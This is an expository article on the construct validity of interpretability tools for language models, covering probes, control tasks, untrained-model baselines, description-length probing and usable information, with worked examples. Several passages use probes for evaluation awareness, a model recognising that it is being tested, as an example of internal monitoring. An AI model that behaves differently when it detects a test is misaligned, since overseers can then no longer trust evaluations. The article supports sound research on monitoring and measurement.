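# Construct validity of learned readout tools for language models

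## Readout tools and what it means for one to be valid

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a measurement as a measure of the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of anxiety, intelligence and other attributes that nobody can observe directly. Researchers who study language models now need it too, because they have tools that convert the numbers inside a running model into statements about concepts, such as that a sentence is false or that the model has recognized a safety test as a test. Nearly all of these tools are trained or fitted, so a statement from one can come from the model, the tool, or a feature of the text that usually accompanies the concept, such as a certain style of prompt.

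### Layers, positions and activations

A language model computes which words are likely to come next in a text. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position, so in "The soup was cold", "soup" is at the second position. The model assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update for each position. Part of the update draws on the vectors at earlier positions, so information about the soup can reach the position of "cold". The layer adds the update to the vector already at that position, so if h enters the layer and the update is u, h + u leaves it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most readout tools take their input from it.

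An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. For a transcript of 1,000 tokens, a target model (the model under study) with 40 layers yields 40,000 activations, each with thousands of entries, so researchers who want to read a concept must first choose which layers and token positions to use. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) averaged the residual stream over all ordinary tokens and repeated this at seven depths. Other researchers use only the activation at the last token of the prompt, or at the token where the model gives its answer.

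### What each tool learns from

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a labeled property from activations. A researcher collects texts, labels each one (as a true or false statement, for example), runs them through the target model without altering it, and stores the activations h. The researcher then fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for one class and low for the other. The function is usually linear but sometimes has one or two hidden layers. Researchers keep it this simple because, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains, with no limit on the function it would be trivial to find one that fits. Probes are the oldest of these tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers searched activations for syntactic categories,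 semantic roles and sentence length.

Researchers can compute a difference-of-means direction without a training loop by averaging the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. The reading is how far a new activation points along this direction. The direction includes every systematic difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. For example, if one set contains deceptive prompts that are also longer than the prompts in the other set, the direction reflects length as well as deception.

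A lens turns an intermediate activation into scores over the model's vocabulary, producing a ranked list of words. Some lenses reuse the target model's own output step. Others add a map for each layer, which researchers fit on ordinary text without concept labels.

A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation as input and describes it or answers questions about it in sentences. Its training examples often pair activations with questions and answers about the prompts that produced those activations. Because it is a full language model, it has also learned what is likely to be true of a text, and it can write a fluent description from that knowledge alone.

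A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Training uses many unlabeled activations and penalizes both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once. Afterwards, a person or another model names a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active and picking a word for what they share. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the features are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity, so a different dictionary can account for the same activations.

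Steering adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, to change its behavior. The vector usually comes from one of the tools above, most simply a difference of means, so it depends on the same prompts as that tool. Steering is not itself a readout tool, but it can check one by showing whether the model's behavior depends on the direction the tool found.

### What a score of 97% leaves open

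Papers on probes report accuracy, the share of correct classifications, and very often AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the cutoff on the score moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose a falsehood probe gives three false statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true statements scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The false statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have an AUROC of 1 and still misclassify half the cases if its cutoff is in the wrong place.

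A probe might sort nouns from verbs with 97% accuracy on sentences outside its training set. That score doesn't show whether the target model has worked out the grammatical role of each word. The activation may carry that role, or it may carry only the identity of the word, with the probe having learned from its training labels that "soup" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. Because new sentences contain mostly old words, a probe that memorized these labels could also score 97%. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general worry that a probe may carry out complex computations of its own or memorize labels, in which case its success reflects its own capacity to learn more than it reflects the structure of the model's representations.

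### Four claims that a reading may support

How much this ambiguity matters depends on the claim. A published reading usually supports one of the four claims below, and authors do not always say which.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The activations carry information about the label | Accuracy on new cases, against baselines such as a probe on the text alone |
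| It is easy to extract | A simple function with few training examples is enough | Control tasks, which have arbitrary labels; comparison of simple and complex probes |
| The model uses it | The model's behavior depends on it | Steering, removal of the information, transplanting activations between runs |
| It is the concept named on the label | The score follows the concept and not its usual companions | Edits that change one cue at a time; agreement across tools; low association with other concepts |

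The weakest claim is presence, that the activations contain information about the label. The activations are computed from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does, and a model that discards little will preserve nearly anything a good reader could find there. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts a line of work from 2020 that treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits that activations and labels share. A balanced yes-or-no label has one bit of uncertainty, so if a probe's average loss on new cases is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label. A more expressive probe can raise this lower bound, so on this view a stronger probe is a better one. The lookup table in the noun example is then acceptable, because a word's identity does carry information about its part of speech. It is a problem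 for the claim that the model itself has worked out the grammar.

Information can be present in a model's activations and easy to extract without affecting the model's behavior. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, had to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes on all 1,200 trials, and half the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was 50%. On the same trials, a probe on the activations at the answer token reached an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8% when tested on logical structures held out of its training. This is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The model's uniform answers are evidence that it doesn't use the information when asked the plain question.

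Hu and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with an example from neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorize it. To support a claim that a system uses the decoded information, researchers have to remove or change that information and check whether later computations change as expected. Even then, the evidence may be limited, because many different accounts of what a component does can predict the same effect from disabling it, and later components sometimes compensate for the damage.

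The claim about the label is separate, and Klein gives a short argument that accuracy cannot establish it. Let T be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 when it does not, and let N be the same for the food. Suppose one probe returns T and another returns T + 0.5N. The second probe scores reviews with good service 1 or 1.5 and reviews with bad service 0 or 0.5, so both probes rank every good-service review above every bad-service one and have an AUROC of 1. But changing only the food moves the second probe's score by 0.5, and anyone who reads that score as a measure of service alone will wrongly attribute the change to service.

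### Reliability, convergent validity and discriminant validity

Psychologists use "reliability" for the degree to which a measurement repeats when incidental choices change. To estimate a probe's reliability, one can retrain it on a different sample of prompts, or reword the prompts, and correlate the old scores with the new. Low reliability limits how strongly a tool's scores can correlate with those of another tool. If two tools have reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64 and independent errors, their scores will correlate at only √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, even if they agree perfectly about the underlying construct. High reliability does not guarantee validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the article that established the subject, note that stable scores can count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory of the construct. For example,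 a probe for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test) should return a different score after someone adds a line to the prompt announcing the test.

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that measure the same construct. The methods need to differ because two linear probes with the same activations and labels will agree for reasons that have little to do with the concept, since they share their method and their mistakes. Psychologists use the term "method variance" for the part of a score that comes from how it was measured. Even different methods can agree and still be wrong. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats whether probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods converge as a separate, easier question than whether any of them recovers the real factors.

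Discriminant validity concerns whether a tool also measures something else. It requires a low enough association with measures of other constructs, though not always zero, because some concepts do go together. Restaurants with good service, for example, often have good food. Klein therefore does not treat a correlation between the two measures as a fault in itself, but does treat it as a fault if the service score still shifts with the food among reviews that rate the service alike. Klein took restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten only the comments on service, or only those on food, and measured how far each rewrite moved a service probe's score, as a share of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. Among the probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best, rewriting the service comments moved the score by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, about as much as it should, but rewriting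 the food comments moved it by anything from −0.10 to 0.89. A researcher relying on convergent evidence alone would therefore have approved all of these probes, including those that responded strongly to food.

Correlations can put rough limits on such contamination. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity suggests that at least 36% is relevant, so the relevant share would lie between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the task may overlap in something other than creativity. The same arithmetic applies to a deception probe and a measure of negative sentiment. Campbell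 and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix of 1959 extends it to several concepts and several tools at once.

### Three accounts of construct validity

These kinds of evidence don't settle what a researcher is claiming by calling a measure valid. Philosophers and psychologists have given three main answers, and a researcher would have to show different things about a probe under each.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from the system of laws in which it occurs, which they call a nomological network. These laws can relate observable quantities to each other, constructs to observables, or constructs to other constructs, and at least some must involve observables. Their example is a test X that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety and correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation could also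 arise if X measured academic ambition. They therefore add correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with loss of intellectual efficiency under electric shock, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, along with negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims. The last two make ambition an unlikely explanation. The case for X rests on the whole pattern of findings, including the absence of correlations where theory predicts none.

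A researcher with a probe for evaluation awareness would have to write down such a pattern. The score should rise when the prompt contains signs of a test, predict whether the model mentions testing in its written reasoning, and stay the same when only the topic changes. If a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the probe, the theory of evaluation awareness, or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl allow the researcher to revise the theory, but only if the revision is then tested on new data. They also doubt that a single coefficient can usually express the result. This process takes a lot of work, and *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* reports that few psychologists have carried it out, although the term "construct validity" is widely used.

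From 1989, Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of how a test's scores are used rather than of the test itself. On their account, validation is an argument that the inferences people draw from a score have enough support. The same probe could therefore be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. If a company uses it to pick transcripts for human review, the company needs to show that the probe works on real traffic as well as on its training prompts, and that reviewers can tolerate the false alarms. If the company cites the probe in a safety report as proof that its model did not detect that it was being tested, it has to show much more, including how to interpret a low score when the probe can miss cases of detection. The argument must also cover the consequences of acting on the score.

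*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues for a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcome. Correlations are at most evidence of this. On this definition, a test is either valid or not, and its precision is a separate question.

To satisfy the causal condition, a researcher has to show that the model has a state corresponding to the concept and that the score varies because this state varies. Adding a positive multiple of w to an activation doesn't show this, because it raises the score w·h + b for any nonzero w, even a random one. Taken literally, the two conditions are also met by the contaminated service probe from the restaurant example, because service is an attribute of the reviews and changes in it cause changes in T + 0.5N. The same probe would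 also count as a valid measure of the food. A researcher who accepts the causal account therefore still needs discriminant evidence to learn what else moves the score.

### Does the case for networks carry over from benchmarks?

In language model research, the debate has mainly concerned benchmarks, the sets of test questions developers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in what the benchmarks set out to measure, their tasks and their scoring, and these problems undermine the conclusions people draw from the results. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that, of the three accounts, Cronbach and Meehl's should guide how benchmarks are fixed.

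Freiesleben argues for a network account of validity by ruling out two alternatives. The causal account requires that a capability such as reasoning exist inside the model, and Freiesleben sees no good evidence for that. Research on model internals has found mechanisms for narrow things like the city of Paris or addition, but not for reasoning in general. Messick and Kane's account doesn't require the capability to exist, but it offers little help in defining "reasoning". A network account defines reasoning by its relations to other capabilities, without assuming that it exists inside the model. In practice, researchers would start from an established theory of human abilities, build benchmarks for narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, and combine the results into scores for broader capabilities. They would then check whether the scores correlate across many models as the theory predicts.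 Reasoning, for example, should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Borsboom had objected that psychological networks are too sparse to pin down any construct. Freiesleben replies that they are sparse because it is difficult to give the same people many tests, which is easy to do with language models.

The advice to settle the meaning first applies easily to probes. Probe builders often start from two sets of contrasting prompts, which in effect defines the concept as whatever separates the two sets. Writing out the network would at least make that choice visible. The reply to Borsboom also holds, since running a probe on another thousand texts takes little compute.

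The reason for rejecting the causal account applies poorly to probes. A benchmark score can be a useful summary of behavior even if nothing inside the model corresponds to "reasoning". A probe reading is a claim about an internal state, so if that state doesn't exist, the reading is wrong, however well it correlates with behavior. Researchers can also set a model's internal state directly and observe the effects, which psychologists cannot do with students. Freiesleben's doubt about existence is still serious for broad concepts, and a successful probe does not remove it. Evaluation awareness might be one state, several states, or a loose collection of cues with no shared internal state behind them. But for an internal reading, whether the state exists is the question under investigation, so doubt about it is not a reason to choose an account that ignores the question.

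Freiesleben's correlations run across models, whereas a probe's run across texts given to a single model. Across models, one variable can dominate the rest. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the capabilities which standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size. Within a single model, size is constant, but prompt length, topic or format can dominate instead. The researcher also sets many of the correlations by choosing the texts. Klein varied how often the nuisance went along with the target in the training data, from half of the cases to nine in ten, and the systematic dependence on the nuisance came mostly from that choice. Sentiment probes picked up first-person wording once the training sample linked it to sentiment, although the two have no natural connection in product reviews.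 A network of correlations among readings can therefore fit its theory closely because the same person assembled both.

A probe thus needs a network to define its concept, and experiments to show that its score depends on a state of that kind. Freiesleben mentions proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary, and Cronbach and Meehl rated a retest after an experimental intervention above one after time alone had passed. Experiments help most when a prediction fails. If a probe's score indicates evaluation awareness but the model behaves as though it were unaware, a correlation cannot show whether the probe or the theory is wrong. Someone with access to the activations can change the suspected state while keeping the prompt's wording fixed, and see whether the probe's score or the model's behavior changes.

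## Measuring how much a probe learns by itself

The noun-and-verb probe could have reached 97% accuracy by using grammatical information in the activations or by memorizing which words are nouns and which are verbs. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by retraining the probe with one possible source of its success removed. They either replace the labels with arbitrary ones that the language model cannot have learned, or keep the labels and take the activations from an untrained model. They can also measure how many labeled examples the probe needs to reach high accuracy.

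### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced what is now the standard check. The probes read activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo starts with a vector for each word that ignores the rest of the sentence, and two recurrent layers then add context. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe receives the activation for one word and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with human-checked tags.

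The procedure depends on the difference between a word type, an entry in the vocabulary such as "soup", and its occurrences in a text. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a random tag for each word type. Hewitt and Liang drew tags with the frequencies they have in real text, so that guessing the commonest tag pays about as well as before. "Soup" might become a past-tense verb.
2. Relabel the corpus, so that every occurrence of "soup" has this tag regardless of context.
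3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new tags.
4. Subtract the probe's accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones, using sentences outside the training set both times. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

ELMo finished training before the random tags existed, so it cannot have learned them. Its activations help the probe only by indicating which word is present, and the probe has to memorize each word's tag separately. The best possible score is slightly below 100% because the probe can only guess the tags of test words that were not in its training data.

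Each word type must keep the same random tag wherever it occurs. If each occurrence of "soup" had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences. Small and large probes would both score at chance, and the subtraction would not measure their ability to memorize. Barez and colleagues describe a control task more briefly, as one that assigns random labels to inputs, so a researcher who follows their description could easily tag each occurrence separately by mistake.

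Hewitt and Liang obtained these accuracies, in percent, on ELMo's first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score within 0.1 points of each other on the real tags, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units is 21.6 points ahead of the linear one on the random tags. It can memorize a tag for nearly every word, so it could have reached its 97.3% on the real tags by memorizing them, without using grammar. The linear probe memorizes much less well but still gets 97.2% of the real tags right, which suggests that it uses a property that words with the same tag share. That property need not come from context, since the vector for a noun in isolation can also resemble those of other nouns.

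Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for the real task. The probe with 10 hidden units still memorized more of the random tags than the linear probe, which weight counts would not have predicted. An ELMo activation has 1,024 entries, so the linear probe has 1,024 × 45 = 46,080 weights, while the 10-unit probe has only 1,024 × 10 + 10 × 45 = 10,690. Dropout, which disables random parts of the input and hidden layers during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but here it lowered the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

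Selectivity can compare probes on one task, but it is a poor way to compare tasks. Hewitt and Liang also had probes find the grammatical parent of each word in a sentence. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for a version with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. These low values don't show that ELMo's activations lack syntax, because the randomly assigned rules are easier to learn than English sentence structure.

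### Why the better layer changes

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first.

The random tags account for the reversal. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the linear probe got 71.2% of them right on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity is probably easier to extract there. Word identity is also a strong clue to a word's real tag, so the first layer may have its small lead because a probe can look up words in it more easily, not because ELMo represents parts of speech better there.

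This is a good reason to distrust the 0.6-point lead, but it doesn't establish that the second layer is better. Anything that makes word identity harder to recover lowers the control score, and this raises selectivity as long as accuracy on the real task doesn't fall. A layer could gain several points of selectivity this way without representing grammar any differently, so it is safer to report both accuracies than only their difference.

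Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.1% accuracy on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone shows no benefit from ELMo's training at that layer. Selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on memorized words with the untrained network.

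### Activations from an untrained model

A year earlier, Zhang and Bowman (2018) had already found that a probe can score well on an untrained network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, they compared recurrent networks trained in several ways with one left at its random starting weights. They probed for parts of speech and for a finer set of 1,327 tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbors. With all the labeled data, the probe on the untrained network scored only 3 points below the best trained model on parts of speech and 8 points below on the finer tags.

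When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and even worse than a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag. They suspected that the probe had been memorizing which combinations of neighboring words go with which tags, something that takes a lot of examples. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single activation, and the untrained network gave better results than any trained one. Random weights scramble a sentence without discarding much of it, so a probe with enough data can still recover the words.

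Unlike a control task, which changes the labels, this baseline keeps the labels and takes the activations from an untrained network. It guards against crediting the network's training with a success that the architecture and input text would produce anyway. The comparison should include a small probe training set, because a large one can hide a real difference between the trained and untrained networks. What the researcher randomizes also matters. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network used ELMo's trained word vectors, for example, whereas Zhang and Bowman's had random ones.

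The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts in which the feature was active. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones on which the feature was active. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores were close to chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

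With random weights, though, a typical feature responded to one token or a handful of tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract. A feature that fires on the word "soup" is easy to explain, so it scores well whether or not the model has learned anything about soup. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap between trained and random models at the smallest sizes, and they cite earlier work in which autoencoders did much better on trained networks, including models trained on chess games.

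Another control randomizes the tool and leaves the target model alone. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. These versions reached 0.87 on a similar interpretability score, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and the gap was about as small on tests of probing and editing. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, since directions tied to arbitrary starting points score nearly as well. The result doesn't show that random directions do as well as learned ones, because one of the constraints was mild. It required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6 of its length.

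### How many bits the labels cost

Zhang and Bowman had to reduce the probe's training data, and Hewitt and Liang had to reduce its size, before accuracy separated real structure from memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced this tuning with a single number that includes how hard the labels are to learn from the activations. In its setup, Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels predictable, both can train the same probe, and Alice needs to send only corrections for the probe's errors.

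In the version they call the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the size of the dataset. Nobody has a probe for the first block, so with K possible labels each one costs log₂K bits. Alice and Bob then both train a probe on the labels sent so far, using the same procedure and random seed, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits. The total is

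L = t₁ · log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1,

where pᵢ stands for the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are 80 yes-or-no labels, split into blocks that end at labels 10, 20, 40 and 80. For simplicity, suppose each probe gives the same probability to every correct label in the next block. The table compares a real task with a control task on which the probe learns more slowly.

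| Labels sent | Probability of the correct label, real task | Bits | Probability of the correct label, control task | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | no probe yet | 10.0 | no probe yet | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 12.9 |
| Total | | 19.2 | | 47.6 |

Encoding the 80 labels without a probe would take 80 bits. Even if both probes reached the same accuracy after training on all 80 examples, the control task would have needed about two and a half times as many bits as the other task, because its probe's early predictions were poor.

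Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo with the part-of-speech control task and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The most striking result came from the layer of word vectors below the two recurrent layers, where the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The codelength, however, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. The probe could learn either set, but it learned the real tags from far fewer examples, presumably because similar words tend to share a tag. Codelength was also more consistent than accuracy across ten settings of the probe. On this layer, accuracy was lower for the real task than for the control in eight settings, whereas the codelength was shorter for the real task in all ten.

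They also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the word vectors but had random weights above them. A probe on the first recurrent layer assigned parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy for the trained model and 95.7% for the random copy. Encoding the part-of-speech labels took 192 kilobits with the trained model and 294 with the random copy. Encoding the labels of grammatical phrases, such as noun phrases, took 570 and 1,081 kilobits.

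Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. Encoding the real tags takes 96 kilobits with the first recurrent layer and 115 with the second, so the first layer is better by description length. Encoding the random tags takes 515 and 717 kilobits, which is about 5.4 times as many as the real tags on the first layer and 6.2 times as many on the second. The second layer therefore still looks better relative to memorizing words. A researcher who wants to know where a probe can learn the tags most easily should choose the first layer. Someone worried that the probe is using word identity has some reason to prefer the second, although a layer can look better merely by making words harder to tell apart.

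Codelengths depend on the number of examples and the kind of probe, so they are comparable only when both are the same. They also cannot reveal every shortcut. If all the deceptive prompts in a dataset are long, a probe needs only a few examples to learn to use prompt length, and the codelength will be short.

### The objection from mutual information

All these methods distinguish between a label that the model encodes and one that the probe has learned to predict. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) rejects this distinction. It argues that probing estimates mutual information, so a stronger probe is a better one, and it proves a result that seems to imply that probing cannot discover anything. Let T be the label, S the sentence and R the activations. The argument has four steps.

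1. How much a model encodes about a label is the mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). This is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the activations.
2. The model computes R from S by a fixed rule, and processing cannot add information. Therefore I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. No two sentences produce exactly the same activations. There are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors, so a coincidence is extremely unlikely. Someone with R could then in principle recover S, which means that I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
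4. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

The argument also applies to untrained networks. An untrained network gives different sentences different activations, so its activations have the same mutual information with the tags as a trained network's. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well an English sentence determines the tags of its words, which is a property of English rather than of the model.

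Extracting a label and learning the task are also no longer distinct, because a probe that has "learned the task" just gives a better estimate of the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues call the distinction a false dichotomy.

They also criticize control tasks more directly. When each word type has one fixed random tag, the ideal probe is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors those that memorize badly. But people who know a language have memorized a great deal, including that "soup" is a noun, and it isn't obvious why a probe for linguistic knowledge should be unable to represent such facts.

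They suggest subtracting what the word alone reveals instead of using a control task. They call the difference, H(T | word) − H(T | R), the gain. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText vectors, which ignore context, left 0.39 bits, and a probe on BERT, a transformer model from 2018, left 0.23. The gain was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT had a positive gain in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, where context matters more, the largest gain was 12%, in English.

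In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. A true gain cannot be negative, because under the uniqueness assumption BERT's activation for a word also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, which would mean that the Turkish information was in BERT's activations but the probe failed to extract it. Their measurements therefore depended on how easy the information was to extract, which their definition leaves out. They acknowledge this gap and recommend that researchers define ease of extraction rigorously.

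### Information that a limited probe can use

The later steps of the argument are hard to fault, so a reply has to start with the definition in the first. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied an alternative in the same year. Their motivating example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. It has high mutual information with the plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

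I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without X as input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss with it. For probing, X is the activation, Y is the label, and V could be the set of all linear probes. If V contains every possible function, the quantity equals ordinary mutual information and the argument of Pimentel and colleagues applies in full. With a smaller V, the argument does not fully apply, because processing X can increase the information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decryption, which adds no information to a text but makes more of its information usable.

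A language model's layers can make information usable to a probe without adding any. Take four equally common descriptions of a meal: "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". Suppose an early layer has one coordinate that is 1 if there is a negation and another that is 1 if the adjective is positive. The description is favorable when exactly one of the two coordinates is 1. A linear probe can do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 every time, for a loss of 1 bit per label, the same as without the activations. The usable information is therefore 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If a later layer adds a coordinate that is 1 for favorable descriptions, the usable information for a linear probe rises to 1 bit and the mutual information stays the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly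 nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

Limiting probes to a family V restores a meaningful difference between layers and between trained and untrained models. It also gives a reason to keep probes simple that doesn't depend on objecting to memorization. Without a limit, a probe's success means little, because a sufficiently complex map can match even a randomly initialized network to a chosen causal model, according to a 2025 result cited by Barez and colleagues. The choice of V still needs justification. A linear family is natural if the model's later layers can extract the information linearly. Whether they do so is a separate question, which researchers test by erasing the information and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

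High usable information does not by itself rule out that the probe is acting as a lookup table. If word identity is linearly available in the activations, a linear probe can use it to predict real tags and, with enough data, random ones too. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also describes a conditional version, which measures the information usable beyond some other variable. When that variable is word identity, the conditional version is Pimentel and colleagues' gain for a limited class of probes, and it comes closest to what a researcher wants to know about grammar. Description length also takes into account how many examples are needed to find a good predictor, whereas I_V assumes that the best predictor in V is already known.

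The measure also has a version for single cases. If a probe without the activation gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and a probe with it gives 0.25, the activation contributed log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that such values can be negative even though the overall measure cannot. Listing the cases with the highest and lowest values quickly shows which texts a probe's average success depends on.

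### When the control score depends on the model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan found a further weakness of control tasks when two checks gave opposite results for the same probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), they tried to avoid using a separate classifier. They put a series of adjustable vectors in front of the sentence and trained only these vectors to make GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produce the right tag as its next token. They compared this prompting probe with two ordinary probes, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The figures are accuracies in percent.

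| Probe | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained copy, real tags | Untrained copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompting probe learns the most by itself when measured by selectivity, but it appears to learn the least when tested on an untrained copy of GPT-2, where it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues trace the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe and so should not depend on the model. But all three probes did much worse on the random tags when GPT-2's weights were random. Trained activations make it easier to tell words apart, so they also help the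 probes memorize random tags.

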